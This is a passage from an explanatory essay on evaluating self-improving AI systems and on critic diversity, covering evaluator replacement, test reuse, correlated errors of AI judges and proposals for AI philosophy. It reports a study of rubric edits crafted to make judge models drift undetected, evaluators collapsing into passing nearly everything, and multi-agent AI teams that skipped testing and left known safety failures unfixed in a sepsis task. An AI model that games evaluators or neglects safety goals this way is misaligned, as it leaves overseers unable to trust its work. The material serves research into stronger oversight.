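3. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best result on the anchor takes over. If there is a tie, the old evaluator stays.
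4. If a new evaluator takes over, the system erases every score that the old one influenced.

The system compares evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy rather than by the raw percentage of judgements they got right. If an evaluator has judged *S* anchor items correctly and *F* incorrectly, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution, which describes how accurate the evaluator might plausibly be. An evaluator with 8 correct judgements out of 10 gets an estimate of about 53%, while one with 75 out of 100 gets about 67%. The second ranks higher despite its slightly lower raw percentage because its longer record leaves less uncertainty about its accuracy.

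Erasing old scores prevents the system from combining scores given by different standards. If a lenient reviewer accepted 40 of one writer's 50 papers and a strict replacement accepted 5 of a newcomer's first 10, keeping all the scores would put the first writer ahead even if the newcomer were better. The system keeps the old papers, and the new reviewer scores them again when the search returns to them. The system also doubles the interval between reviewer replacements each time, so the number of re-scorings is at most twice the number of evaluations in the search.

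Iacob and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a replacement can lose. Let *Q* be an evaluator's exact score on the anchor, and suppose that every estimate of *Q* is within η of the exact value. Then

*Q*(new evaluator) ≥ *Q*(old evaluator) − 2η

Suppose η is 3 points. An old evaluator with a true score of 80 might get an estimate of 77, and a challenger with a true score of 75 might get 78. The challenger would then replace the old evaluator, lowering the true score by 5 points. The loss could not exceed 6 points, because each of the two estimates can be wrong by at most 3. If the system tested every candidate on the whole anchor, η would be zero and every replacement would raise *Q*. The bound applies to one replacement at a time, so small losses could add up.

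The bound also applies only to performance on the anchor. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, while a good anchor ties them to the judgements it contains.

### What the Red Queen experiments found

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of difficult software tasks, the best coding agent from the Red Queen search passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%). The best agent from a search with a fixed evaluator passed 21 (75.0%), a difference of only two tasks. Both agents used OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra at its lowest reasoning setting. On another coding benchmark, Polyglot, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166.

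It isn't clear that better evaluation produced the gain on DeepSWE. The coding agents always had the benchmark's own tests as an anchor, and the evolving evaluator reviewed their code in addition. The search had replaced this reviewer three times when it found the winning agent, and replaced it eight more times by the end. Only the last reviewer was any good at telling working code from faulty code. It accepted 35.0% of the patches that passed the tests and 20.8% of those that failed, while every earlier reviewer accepted more than 80% of the failing patches. The winning agent therefore appeared while the reviewer was giving the search very little information. Another possible explanation for the gain is that the reviewer and the coder shared much of their code, so attempts to improve one sometimes helped the other.

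The evidence that evaluators improved is stronger when they are checked against human judgements. In one test, graders from four kinds of search marked 548 proofs that people had already marked. The grader from the full system agreed with the human marks 67.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the grader from a search that never replaced its evaluator. But the grader from another search with a fixed evaluator reached 65.7%, and all these figures were uncertain by about 10 points either way.

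Paper writers and proof writers have no anchor, because nobody has correct marks for work the system has just produced. Their scores can therefore be compared only within one epoch, so they don't show whether the best writer in the fifth epoch is better than the best in the second. Such scores can also be misleading. In an experiment with a fixed reviewer, the reviewer was accepting all 75 of the writer's test papers by the end, although it judged only about 78% of the human papers correctly.

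To compare writers, Iacob and colleagues had the same panel of four automated reviewers mark all the papers. The panel accepted 40.5% of papers by the best Red Queen writer and 21.8% by the writer from the fixed-evaluator search. All four reviewers preferred the Red Queen writer, so one lenient reviewer can't explain the result. However, no human expert read the papers, and the reviewers could share a weakness.

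For proofs, the result depended on which graders were included. Three automated graders gave the best Red Queen prover an average of 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. But one of those graders had developed in the same search as the prover, and without it the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. The Red Queen prover still beat the one from the fixed-evaluator search, which scored 3.60.

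The researchers also changed how they rewarded reviewers, because the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. They collected AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The reviewer that won under this rule accepted about 30% of papers from the Red Queen writers and 32% of human papers. It was 80% accurate on human papers, compared with 88% for the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search.

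This may have corrected a bias that the anchor could not detect because it contained only human-written papers. But equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody had checked that. The change also weakens the guarantee, because the collection of AI-written papers changes between epochs. A replacement can now lose up to 2η plus any shift in scores caused by the new collection.

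*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) adds that comparing an evolving evaluator with a frozen one tests whether adaptation helps, but not whether the system has become better at improving itself. To test that, researchers would have to start an earlier and a later version of the improver from the same point and compare what each produces. Pu and colleagues cite a review of 26 studies that claimed to improve an improvement procedure. Only four of those studies made this comparison with equal budgets.

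### Reusing the same test

An anchor contains a limited number of items, and a search may use it hundreds of times. A student who took the same exam every week and was told only the total mark could gradually work out the answers by changing a few each time. The mark would rise even if the student learned nothing else about the subject.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, identify three ways a system can promote a change that doesn't help. If it picks the best of several candidates, it tends to pick a lucky one. If it runs many tests, some will give a false positive. And if earlier results influence later candidates, those candidates may fit the quirks of the test set. Ordinary statistical corrections deal with the first two problems, but they assume that test results did not influence the candidates.

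REUSE, a method Sun and colleagues published in September 2026, limits the feedback available to the search. After each round, the part of the system that proposes changes receives only the name of the promoted candidate, if there is one. It does not receive scores or the results of individual tasks.

REUSE decides whether to promote a candidate by applying a sign test to the tasks on which the candidate and the current system get different results. Suppose they differ on 20 tasks and the candidate wins 15 of them. If the two systems were equally good, the candidate would have a 50% chance of winning each of these tasks and about a 2.1% chance of winning 15 or more. That would be fairly good evidence that the candidate is better if this were the only planned comparison, but not if it were one of thousands.

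REUSE therefore divides a total error budget, α, among all the comparisons that could arise. In round *t*, after *p* promotions and with *K* candidates in each round, one comparison may use

δ = α·*w*·*v* / (C(*t* − 1, *p*)·*K*^(*p* + 1))

Here *w* is 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) and *v* is 1/((*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)). These weights divide the budget among rounds and numbers of promotions. C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had promotions, and *K*^*p* is the number of ways to choose the candidates promoted in them. Their product is the number of possible histories. One more factor of *K* accounts for the candidates in the current round.

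The proposer learns about the test set only through this history. Once we fix a history and the proposer's data and random choices, the candidates no longer depend on the test set, and the ordinary sign test is valid. The budgets for all possible histories sum to at most α, so with α at 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a real improvement on the kind of task the test set represents.

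The cost is that small improvements become harder to detect as the search goes on. If the two systems get different results on a proportion *d* of tasks and there are *n* tasks, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about

√(2*d* × ln(2/δ) / *n*)

The table works this out for α = 0.05, eight candidates a round, 10,000 tasks and 10% disagreement.

| | Round 1 | Round 10, after two promotions |
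|---|---|---|
| Possible histories | 1 | 2,304 |
| Error budget for one comparison | about 0.0016 | about 0.000000002 |
| Smallest detectable gain | about 1.2 points | about 2.0 points |

The systems disagree on 1,000 tasks, so the candidate has to win about 560 of them in round 1 and about 600 in round 10. The error budget shrinks by a factor of about 760,000, but the required gain rises by only 70% because that gain depends on the square root of a logarithm. A gain of 1.5 points would probably pass in round 1 and fail in round 10.

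Sun and colleagues tried REUSE on one task, building a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. A small language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. They ran the search 60 times for each rule for promoting candidates, half with 2,000 test examples and half with 10,000. They checked every promotion on 50,000 examples that no search had used. With the worst rule and the smaller test set, 20.7% of promotions were false, meaning they brought no improvement or made the program worse. With REUSE, none of about 270 promotions was false.

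The false promotions did surprisingly little harm. With 2,000 examples, promoting whichever candidate scored best led to 75 false promotions, but the programs still improved by 7.04 points, compared with 7.02 under REUSE. The advantage of REUSE was knowing which changes had helped. A simpler rule that divided the error budget equally among all comparisons, like REUSE, made no false promotions, but its programs improved by only 2.35 points. REUSE may have done better because it allows weaker evidence in the first few rounds. The simpler rule made no allowance for candidates that adapt to the test set, so the experiment doesn't show that adaptation caused many of the errors.

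REUSE also assumes a fixed way of scoring each task. If the scoring is biased, REUSE can certify a long series of changes that improve the biased score. Developers could instead use it to decide whether a new evaluator matches human judgements better than the old one, since an evaluator's judgement on each anchor item is either right or wrong. But anchors are often small. With 100 items, 20% disagreement and eight challengers, the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 17 points even in the first round, which is larger than most of the differences between reviewers in the Red Queen experiments.

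### Changing the scoring criteria

Many judge models follow a rubric, a written list of scoring criteria. A developer can change such a judge by editing a few sentences, then check the result on a benchmark of human preferences. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this check can miss a serious change.

Ding and colleagues paired each benchmark with a different collection of human preferences, which represented the setting where developers would use the judge. They then searched for edits that looked like ordinary improvements and preserved the judge's accuracy on the benchmark, but made it disagree with people more often in the other setting. The edits left the judge model itself unchanged, yet its accuracy in that setting fell by up to 9.5% for judgements of helpfulness and up to 27.9% for harmlessness. When they trained other models on the judge's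 verdicts, those models acquired the same shift in preferences. Adding examples of correct judgements, using several judges and checking against several benchmarks all reduced the effect but did not remove it.

The researchers were looking for harmful edits, so these figures don't measure how often a well-meant edit does the same damage. But they show that an evaluator can pass its anchor and still drift on other material. A rule like the one in the Red Queen Gödel Machine would not detect such drift if the anchor were the benchmark.

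Keeping the criteria fixed can also hold a system back. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes RuHarness, which improves the instructions, tools and memory around a language model without retraining the model. RuHarness writes criteria that describe recurring mistakes, such as giving an answer without checking it, and uses them to decide what to fix next. A judge checks each attempt against each criterion without seeing whether the attempt succeeded. RuHarness then compares the judge's verdicts with the results to find which criteria distinguish successes from failures.

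In RuHarness, a new criterion starts on probation and becomes active if it proves useful. It becomes dormant when the mistake it checks for stops appearing, and RuHarness can reactivate it if the mistake returns. RuHarness eventually retires criteria that remain uninformative.

With one of the two models tested, agents averaged 53.7% on unseen tasks in five areas when RuHarness's criteria could change, 44.4% when it kept its initial criteria, and 45.8% when it used none. The original agent had scored 44.2%. Changing criteria did best in all five areas. Chen, Yan and colleagues suggest that outdated criteria directed the system towards problems it had already solved. But frozen criteria did better than no criteria in three areas, and much worse only in office work and writing code.

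RuHarness can safely revise its criteria partly because it doesn't use them to make the final decision on a change. It adopts a change only if the agent's score on a separate set of tasks rises by more than a fixed threshold, and the scoring method for those tasks never changes. A poor criterion may waste effort on the wrong problem, but it can't make a worse agent count as a better one.

Pu and colleagues report an experiment without that protection, in which a system revised its skills and its measure of written reports together. When the experimenters removed the anchors, the measure passed almost every report, while a separate score for the skills rose. The system had improved at part of its work while its evaluator stopped distinguishing good reports from bad ones, so a developer who looked only at the skill score would have missed the failure.

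## Does self-correction need critics who differ from one another?

A second judge might have noticed that the measure was passing almost every report, but only if it did not share the first judge's weakness. People face the same problem. The physician's colleagues may spot the flaw in her method, but those who trained where she did may well have learned the same method.

### Peirce's cable and Longino's norms

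Peirce thought inquiry belongs to a community. In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), he objected to making individuals the judges of truth, and wrote that nobody can reasonably hope to reach the ultimate philosophy alone. He advised philosophers to rely on the number and variety of their arguments, which can be strong together even if each is weak, like the fibres of a cable. Ten years later he added that each person makes only a limited number of inferences before dying, so only a community that outlasts its members can reach the long run on which his defence of induction depends.

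The American philosopher Helen Longino worked out what such a community has to do, in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). She started from the fact that data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions. Anthropologists who assumed that hunting by men drove human evolution saw ancient chipped stones as hunting tools. Others, who thought that gathering by women mattered more, saw tools for digging up and preparing plants. People rarely notice an assumption that everyone around them shares, so they need critics who don't share it. Longino proposed four conditions for effective criticism:

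- The community has venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and values criticism about as highly as original research.
- There is uptake, meaning that people change their views over time in response to criticism and don't merely put up with it.
- Critics can appeal to publicly recognised standards, which make their objections relevant to the people they criticise.
- Members have tempered equality of intellectual authority. Nobody wins by power or rank alone, but the community can give more weight to people who have shown expertise.

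The need for shared standards conflicts with the need for different critics. If everyone accepts the physician's rule that a remedy works when most patients recover, nobody will tell her to look at the untreated patients. But a critic who judges remedies by whether an ancient text recommends them gives her no reason to listen. Longino answers that critics need to share only some standards and can use those to criticise others, much as Neurath's sailors stand on one plank to replace another. The most useful critic would then agree with the physician about a good deal but disagree about whatever is wrong, though nobody knows in advance what that is.

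*How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that whatever keeps scientists trying different approaches can also stop them from agreeing quickly on a theory that works.

### Four researchers and two treatments

Even people who share all their standards can benefit from disagreeing for a while. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) describes four medical researchers who know an old treatment well and wonder whether a new one is better. Each uses the treatment she thinks is more likely to be better. If all four favor the old treatment, their work teaches them nothing about the new one.

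Suppose the new treatment really is better, but the two researchers who try it, C and D, both get slightly discouraging results. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so each multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The table shows how confident each researcher is that the new treatment is better.

| Researcher | At the start | If everyone sees both results | If each sees only her own |
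|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 33% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 49% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

If they pool their results, all four fall below 50% and return to the old treatment. Nobody is then testing the new one, so they never find out that they were wrong. The probability of this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If they don't share results, D stays above 50% and runs another trial, which may correct the mistake. All four reasoned properly from the evidence they had, and the fault lay in how the group stopped collecting it.

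Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds. Groups in which each researcher heard from only two neighbours found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone, but they took much longer. In a later run with ten researchers, the two-neighbour groups succeeded about 97% of the time and the fully connected groups about 89%.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) showed that the advantage of communicating less depends on how hard the problem is. Zollman had compared a treatment that works 50% of the time with a new one that works 50.1% of the time. With six researchers who each treat 1,000 patients a round, the advantage is only about 2 percentage points if the new treatment works 51% of the time, and disappears if it works 53% of the time or more. The advantage also shrinks when researchers treat more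 patients in each round. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that "communicate less" is poor advice, because a real community can rarely tell whether it is in the narrow range where this would help, and other ways of improving its chances work better. Zollman (2025) now also describes the relationship between networks and belief as far from simple.

Rosenstock and colleagues do accept the broader finding that a community benefits when its members keep different opinions for a time. This may matter in philosophy, where the evidence for one method over another is often weak. The model gives some reason to keep a few people working on an unpopular method, though philosophers could not test whether that method is better by counting recoveries, as doctors can with a treatment.

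### Can diversity beat ability?

Zollman's researchers all had the same skills. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page studied groups whose members search for answers in different ways. In their simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value up to 100. Each solver has three step sizes between 1 and 12. She checks the points those distances ahead, moves whenever she finds a higher value, and stops when none of her steps helps. Group members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped. Ten solvers chosen at random reached an average value of 94.5, compared with 92.6 for the ten who did best alone. The best solvers tended to have similar step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places.

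Hong and Page also proved that if a group is large enough and the pool it comes from is larger still, a random group will almost certainly outperform a group of the best individuals. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best answer alone, that one solver is better than all the rest, and that wherever a group might get stuck, somebody in the pool can find an improvement. As the pool grows, the best individuals become copies of the single best solver, so they all get stuck in the same places. But for any wrong answer, a large random group will include someone who can improve on it.

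The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is close to trivial. Hong and Page assume that somebody can always improve on a wrong answer, so a group that includes all the relevant people cannot fail. They compare it with a group of clones, which can fail. Thompson also thought the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, not diversity. Daniel Singer later answered that complaint by finding that groups chosen for their diversity do better in the simulation than random ones. But when Singer, Patrick Grim and others made the values change more smoothly from point to point, groups of the best solvers often won.

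Thompson is right that the theorem doesn't show that diverse groups of people generally outperform expert ones. It does show why a second copy of an excellent critic may add nothing. But it assumes that the solvers, though they search differently, share a perfect standard for judging which answer is better. If philosophers disagree about that standard, one may make a change that they consider an improvement but the next thinks makes the answer worse.

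### How nine judges become two

Some groups vote instead of searching. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters decide independently and each is right more than half the time, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. Developers often rely on similar reasoning when they ask several AI models to judge an answer.

Shared errors destroy most of this gain. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry roughly as much information as

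*N* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems (2026)* gives an approximation for how often the majority is right when each judge is right with probability *p*:

Φ((*p* − ½) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*))

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The table applies both formulas to judges who are each right 70% of the time.

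| Correlation of errors | Independent votes from 9 judges | Majority of 9 is right | Majority of 99 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 79% | 83% |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 74% | 75% |

With a correlation of 0.4, adding another 90 judges raises the majority's accuracy by about one percentage point. That accuracy also depends on the pattern of shared errors. If nine judges all gave the same verdict on 40% of questions and voted independently on the rest, the correlation would also be 0.4, but the majority would be right about 82% of the time.

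*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member was right more often than the panel. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

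### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kohli's panel is not unusual. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

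Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Repeated answers from one model are even less independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model, compared with 0.59 between answers from different models. Thirty answers from one model were equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates.

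Some of these apparent mistakes may be due to flawed questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds (2024)* looked at questions that all 37 of its models got wrong and found a few where such a flaw had led all or nearly all the models to the same "wrong" answer. Models' errors also overlap more on some tasks than on others. *Response drift across frontier large language models (2026)* found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, though in Kohli's panel those two had the most similar errors of any pair. A developer therefore cannot assume that critics who are independent on one set of tasks will be independent on another.

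Answers to open-ended questions may be more relevant to philosophy. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave many models 100 open-ended requests and compared the meanings of the responses using a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

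In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply that two answers to the same request will score as similar on this scale even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20–32% still scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs from the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests, and people may also favor river metaphors. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, about 80% of the metaphors used a river, while the rest included pickpockets, glaciers and candles. They also found that changing the prompt made responses more varied.

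### Teams that review their own work

Criticism can also fail because nobody acts on it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers). In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which to sacrifice.

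With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the two weakest. Srinivasan and colleagues tried having the programmers review one another's work, giving each programmer a separate reviewer, and sending everything to the manager for approval. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models but not others.

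Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better, though not with every model. The most reliable remedy combined a lead with a document of safety requirements written by the manager. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were smaller and a lead alone helped inconsistently, but the combination again did best.

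Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover this, they were more likely to leave it for someone else to fix. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but only 16% in the news task.

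Every agent in a team ran on the same model, so the experiment compares ways of organising near-copies and does not show whether more varied critics would have done better. Longino's conditions suggest one explanation of the results. Peer review gave the agents a venue for criticism, but the safety lead was responsible for uptake, which means making sure the team responded to that criticism. A lead with the final say can also make its own errors permanent, which is a reason to let the other agents challenge it.

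### Differences that matter

Choosing critics from different companies does not make them independent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, models from different leading companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Changing the prompt style made no clear difference among the smaller models tested, but mixing strong and weak models did. The errors of six leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of five smaller ones, so adding the smaller models doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

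Critics' accuracy matters as well as their independence. On the same questions, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. On another set, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel scored higher, 71.3% to 68.0%. A weak critic seems most useful where the strong ones are unreliable.

Critics who sound different may still make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their responses, as a computer does to make a file smaller. Two texts that compress much better together than separately share patterns, regardless of their meaning. After adjustment for which characters the texts used, pairs of models with fewer shared patterns also shared fewer errors on ten unrelated sets of questions. Differences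 in meaning alone predicted almost nothing. The effect was modest, but the measure doesn't require correct answers, so developers could apply it to models that write philosophy, though they would have to assume that it predicts shared errors there too.

A critic who is right is also of little use if the others cannot recognise it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model answered 98.4% of them correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. When models failed, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A model in the minority might still win the argument by citing the relevant statute, because the others accept statutes as a standard, but a lone dissenter in a dispute about free will has no comparable standard to cite.

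Human critics might add some of the independence that AI models lack. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites earlier research that found correlations of typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different questions. Kohli's estimate that ten people are worth four to six independent votes is weaker evidence, because Kohli simulated those people by drawing answers at random from the pooled human responses.

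People can also draw on experience that no model learned from text. A physician has watched patients recover, and a patient knows what the remedy felt like. But people have shared blind spots too, and they may pick up the models' blind spots if they take their opinions from models. Human critics are probably more useful if they form their own view before seeing a model's. Zhou's judge caught far more errors when it wrote down its own answer before looking at another, and a philosopher who reads a model's argument first may lose much of the independence that made her worth asking.

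## Could an AI system reach better philosophical methods from flawed ones?

If AI systems produce philosophy faster than people can read it, it will be hard to find enough human critics. Wei Dai fears that these systems will become very capable before they become competent at philosophy. If that happens, they will make, or help people make, decisions that depend on philosophical questions, using methods that nobody understands well.

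Dai thinks people understand the methods of science much better than those of philosophy. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* describes how Dai reached this view. An interest in science led Dai to ask why science works, and Bayesian probability with a universal prior like Solomonoff's seemed an elegant answer. That prior gives an exact definition of an ideal learner. Dai then asked where probability theory comes from, which led to decision theory, and then asked where decision theory comes from. It seems to come from philosophers doing philosophy, and nobody has an exact account of what they are doing.

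In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compared philosophy with a task that image generators used to do badly. They drew people with six fingers, partly because their training data contained few clear pictures of hands. Developers could work on this because anyone can take more photographs, the anatomy of hands is no mystery, and a glance shows whether a drawing is right. Good philosophy is scarce in training data too, but nobody can quickly produce more of it, state the principles behind it or easily tell whether a system has improved. (Image generators have since become much better at hands.)

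### Will competence come with general ability?

Some people expect AI systems to become good at philosophy without special effort. The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argues for this from human evolution in *Can AI do philosophy?*. Being right about philosophical puzzles didn't help our ancestors have more children, but the general intelligence that helped them survive also let their descendants work out, for instance, that logical positivism is false. Training AI systems for general intelligence might have the same side effect. Adelstein thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

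The analogy shows that philosophical ability can arise when nothing selects for it, but not that it would keep pace with other abilities. Humans have had general intelligence for a long time, and philosophers still disagree about free will. Bentham's Bulldog also admits that better reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more coherent, which would leave it in error if it started from mistaken assumptions.

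The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is a science, and differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. If he is right, a system that learns theoretical physics may already have much of what it needs to do philosophy. But a system that rejects quantum mechanics will soon design devices that fail, whereas it could adopt a false theory of ethics without encountering anything it would recognise as a failure.

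A commenter on Dai's post about hands expected developers to make AI systems competent at philosophy by using the existing literature and human feedback. If that failed, the commenter argued, people would notice and wouldn't hand power to systems they knew were incompetent, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Dai replied that AI systems may become so persuasive that people can't defend themselves against bad philosophical arguments, and that people might lock in their present values out of loyalty to a religion or an ideology. The comparison with mathematics is also weak because employers can check a proof more reliably than a philosophical argument.

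Another critic, replying to *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, thought that people get lost in long chains of abstract reasoning unless they regularly test themselves against reality, and recommended building companies and institutions. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had clarified that way. The critic mentioned practical decisions and a better understanding of one's own values, which partly answers Dai but doesn't help much with more abstract questions, such as the nature of time. If the critic is right that good philosophy needs such feedback, then AI systems that philosophise without it face a bigger problem than Dai's opponents suppose.

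### A question to test the proposals

Several people have proposed procedures for getting good philosophy out of AI systems. Following one question through these procedures makes it easier to see where they could fail. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has placed two boxes in front of you. The open one contains $1,000. The closed one contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

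Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box can expect $990,000 and people who take both can expect $11,000, so it recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends the act that will cause the best results. It recommends taking both boxes, because the predictor has already filled them and taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever the closed one contains.

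AI systems that can predict one another's choices could often face a similar situation. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith names decision theory as an area where the wrong approach could have catastrophic effects in conflicts and negotiations between AI systems.

### Philosophers grade AIs, which grade their successors

Bentham's Bulldog calls the first proposal the escalating ladder:

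1. Philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, whether or not they reach conclusions the philosophers accept.
2. Developers modify the systems to earn better grades, until they are somewhat better than most human philosophers.
3. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.
4. Developers build several ladders from different models and trust the conclusions on which they converge.

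At every step, a judge has to recognise work better than its own. People can do this to some extent. It is much easier to see that Derek Parfit was an excellent moral philosopher than to write like him. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks it would be surprising if this ability suddenly failed at some level. But it might weaken gradually. A weak chess player can follow a grandmaster's explanation of a move without knowing whether a better move existed. Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, discussed the proposal with Adelstein and doubted that repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. They also discussed the risk that graders would reject conclusions that seem weird to humans, and so lock in something mediocre.

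Now suppose the systems write essays on Newcomb's problem, and 60% of the first generation's essays favour taking both boxes. The graders try to mark only the reasoning, but they find arguments for their own view slightly easier to follow. They pass 55% of the essays that favour both boxes and 45% of equally good essays that favour one. Developers train the next generation on the essays that passed. If this continues, each round multiplies the odds that an essay favours both boxes by 55/45, and after ten rounds about 92% of the essays will favour both.

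The developers could easily miss the bias, because with 100 essays on each side, unbiased graders would produce a gap of 10 points or more about one time in six. The developers also can't hide an essay's conclusion from the graders, because the reasoning reveals it. If the same philosophers graded the first rung of several ladders, the ladders would all drift the same way, and the developers would take that convergence as a sign of truth. Ladders that began with philosophers of opposite views would give a better test, because if the ladders ended up far apart, everyone would know that the method had not settled the question.

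### Borrowing rules from checkable questions

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, described the second proposal in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He wants to develop a science of rules of reasoning by finding out which ones work:

1. Developers train systems to follow different sets of rules. One set might give more weight to intuitions about cases, another to simple theories.
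2. They test the systems on questions with known answers and pick the rules that do best. The set should be small and simple, so that nobody can hide the answers inside it.
3. They train an AI system to deceive people while obeying the rules, and improve the rules until it can't.
4. They apply the surviving rules to questions that nobody can check.

Shulman's example of a rule that works comes from scientific publishing. He says only about half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate. Some journals now accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result, and those studies have replicated about as often as their statistics imply they should.

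Philosophical questions are harder than these, so Shulman also suggests harder tests, such as giving a system only what people knew in 1900 and seeing whether it can foresee quantum mechanics. He acknowledges that there are few independent historical questions of this kind. A system that has learned from its mistakes about quantum mechanics has also picked up a hint about nuclear weapons, so asking it to foresee those weapons would no longer be a fair test.

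The argument is weakest where it moves from questions people can check to questions they can't. Rules that give the same answers to every checkable question may still give different answers to the rest, much as Reichenbach's rival rules agreed in the long run but differed at every point before it. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions, but replies that if systems with excellent rules can't be trusted on such questions, it is hard to see what could be. That may be so, but it isn't evidence that these systems would answer such questions correctly.

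A set of reasoning rules can score well on a test that doesn't test every rule in it. Suppose one set includes causal decision theory and scores 91% on questions about proofs, chemistry and next month's prices, while another includes evidential decision theory and scores 89%. The two theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which somebody has predicted the system's own choice. None of the test questions involves such a prediction, so the theories give the same advice throughout. The first set scored higher because it also contained a better rule about simplicity. Developers who adopt the whole set also adopt causal decision theory, and the scores don't show that they never tested it.

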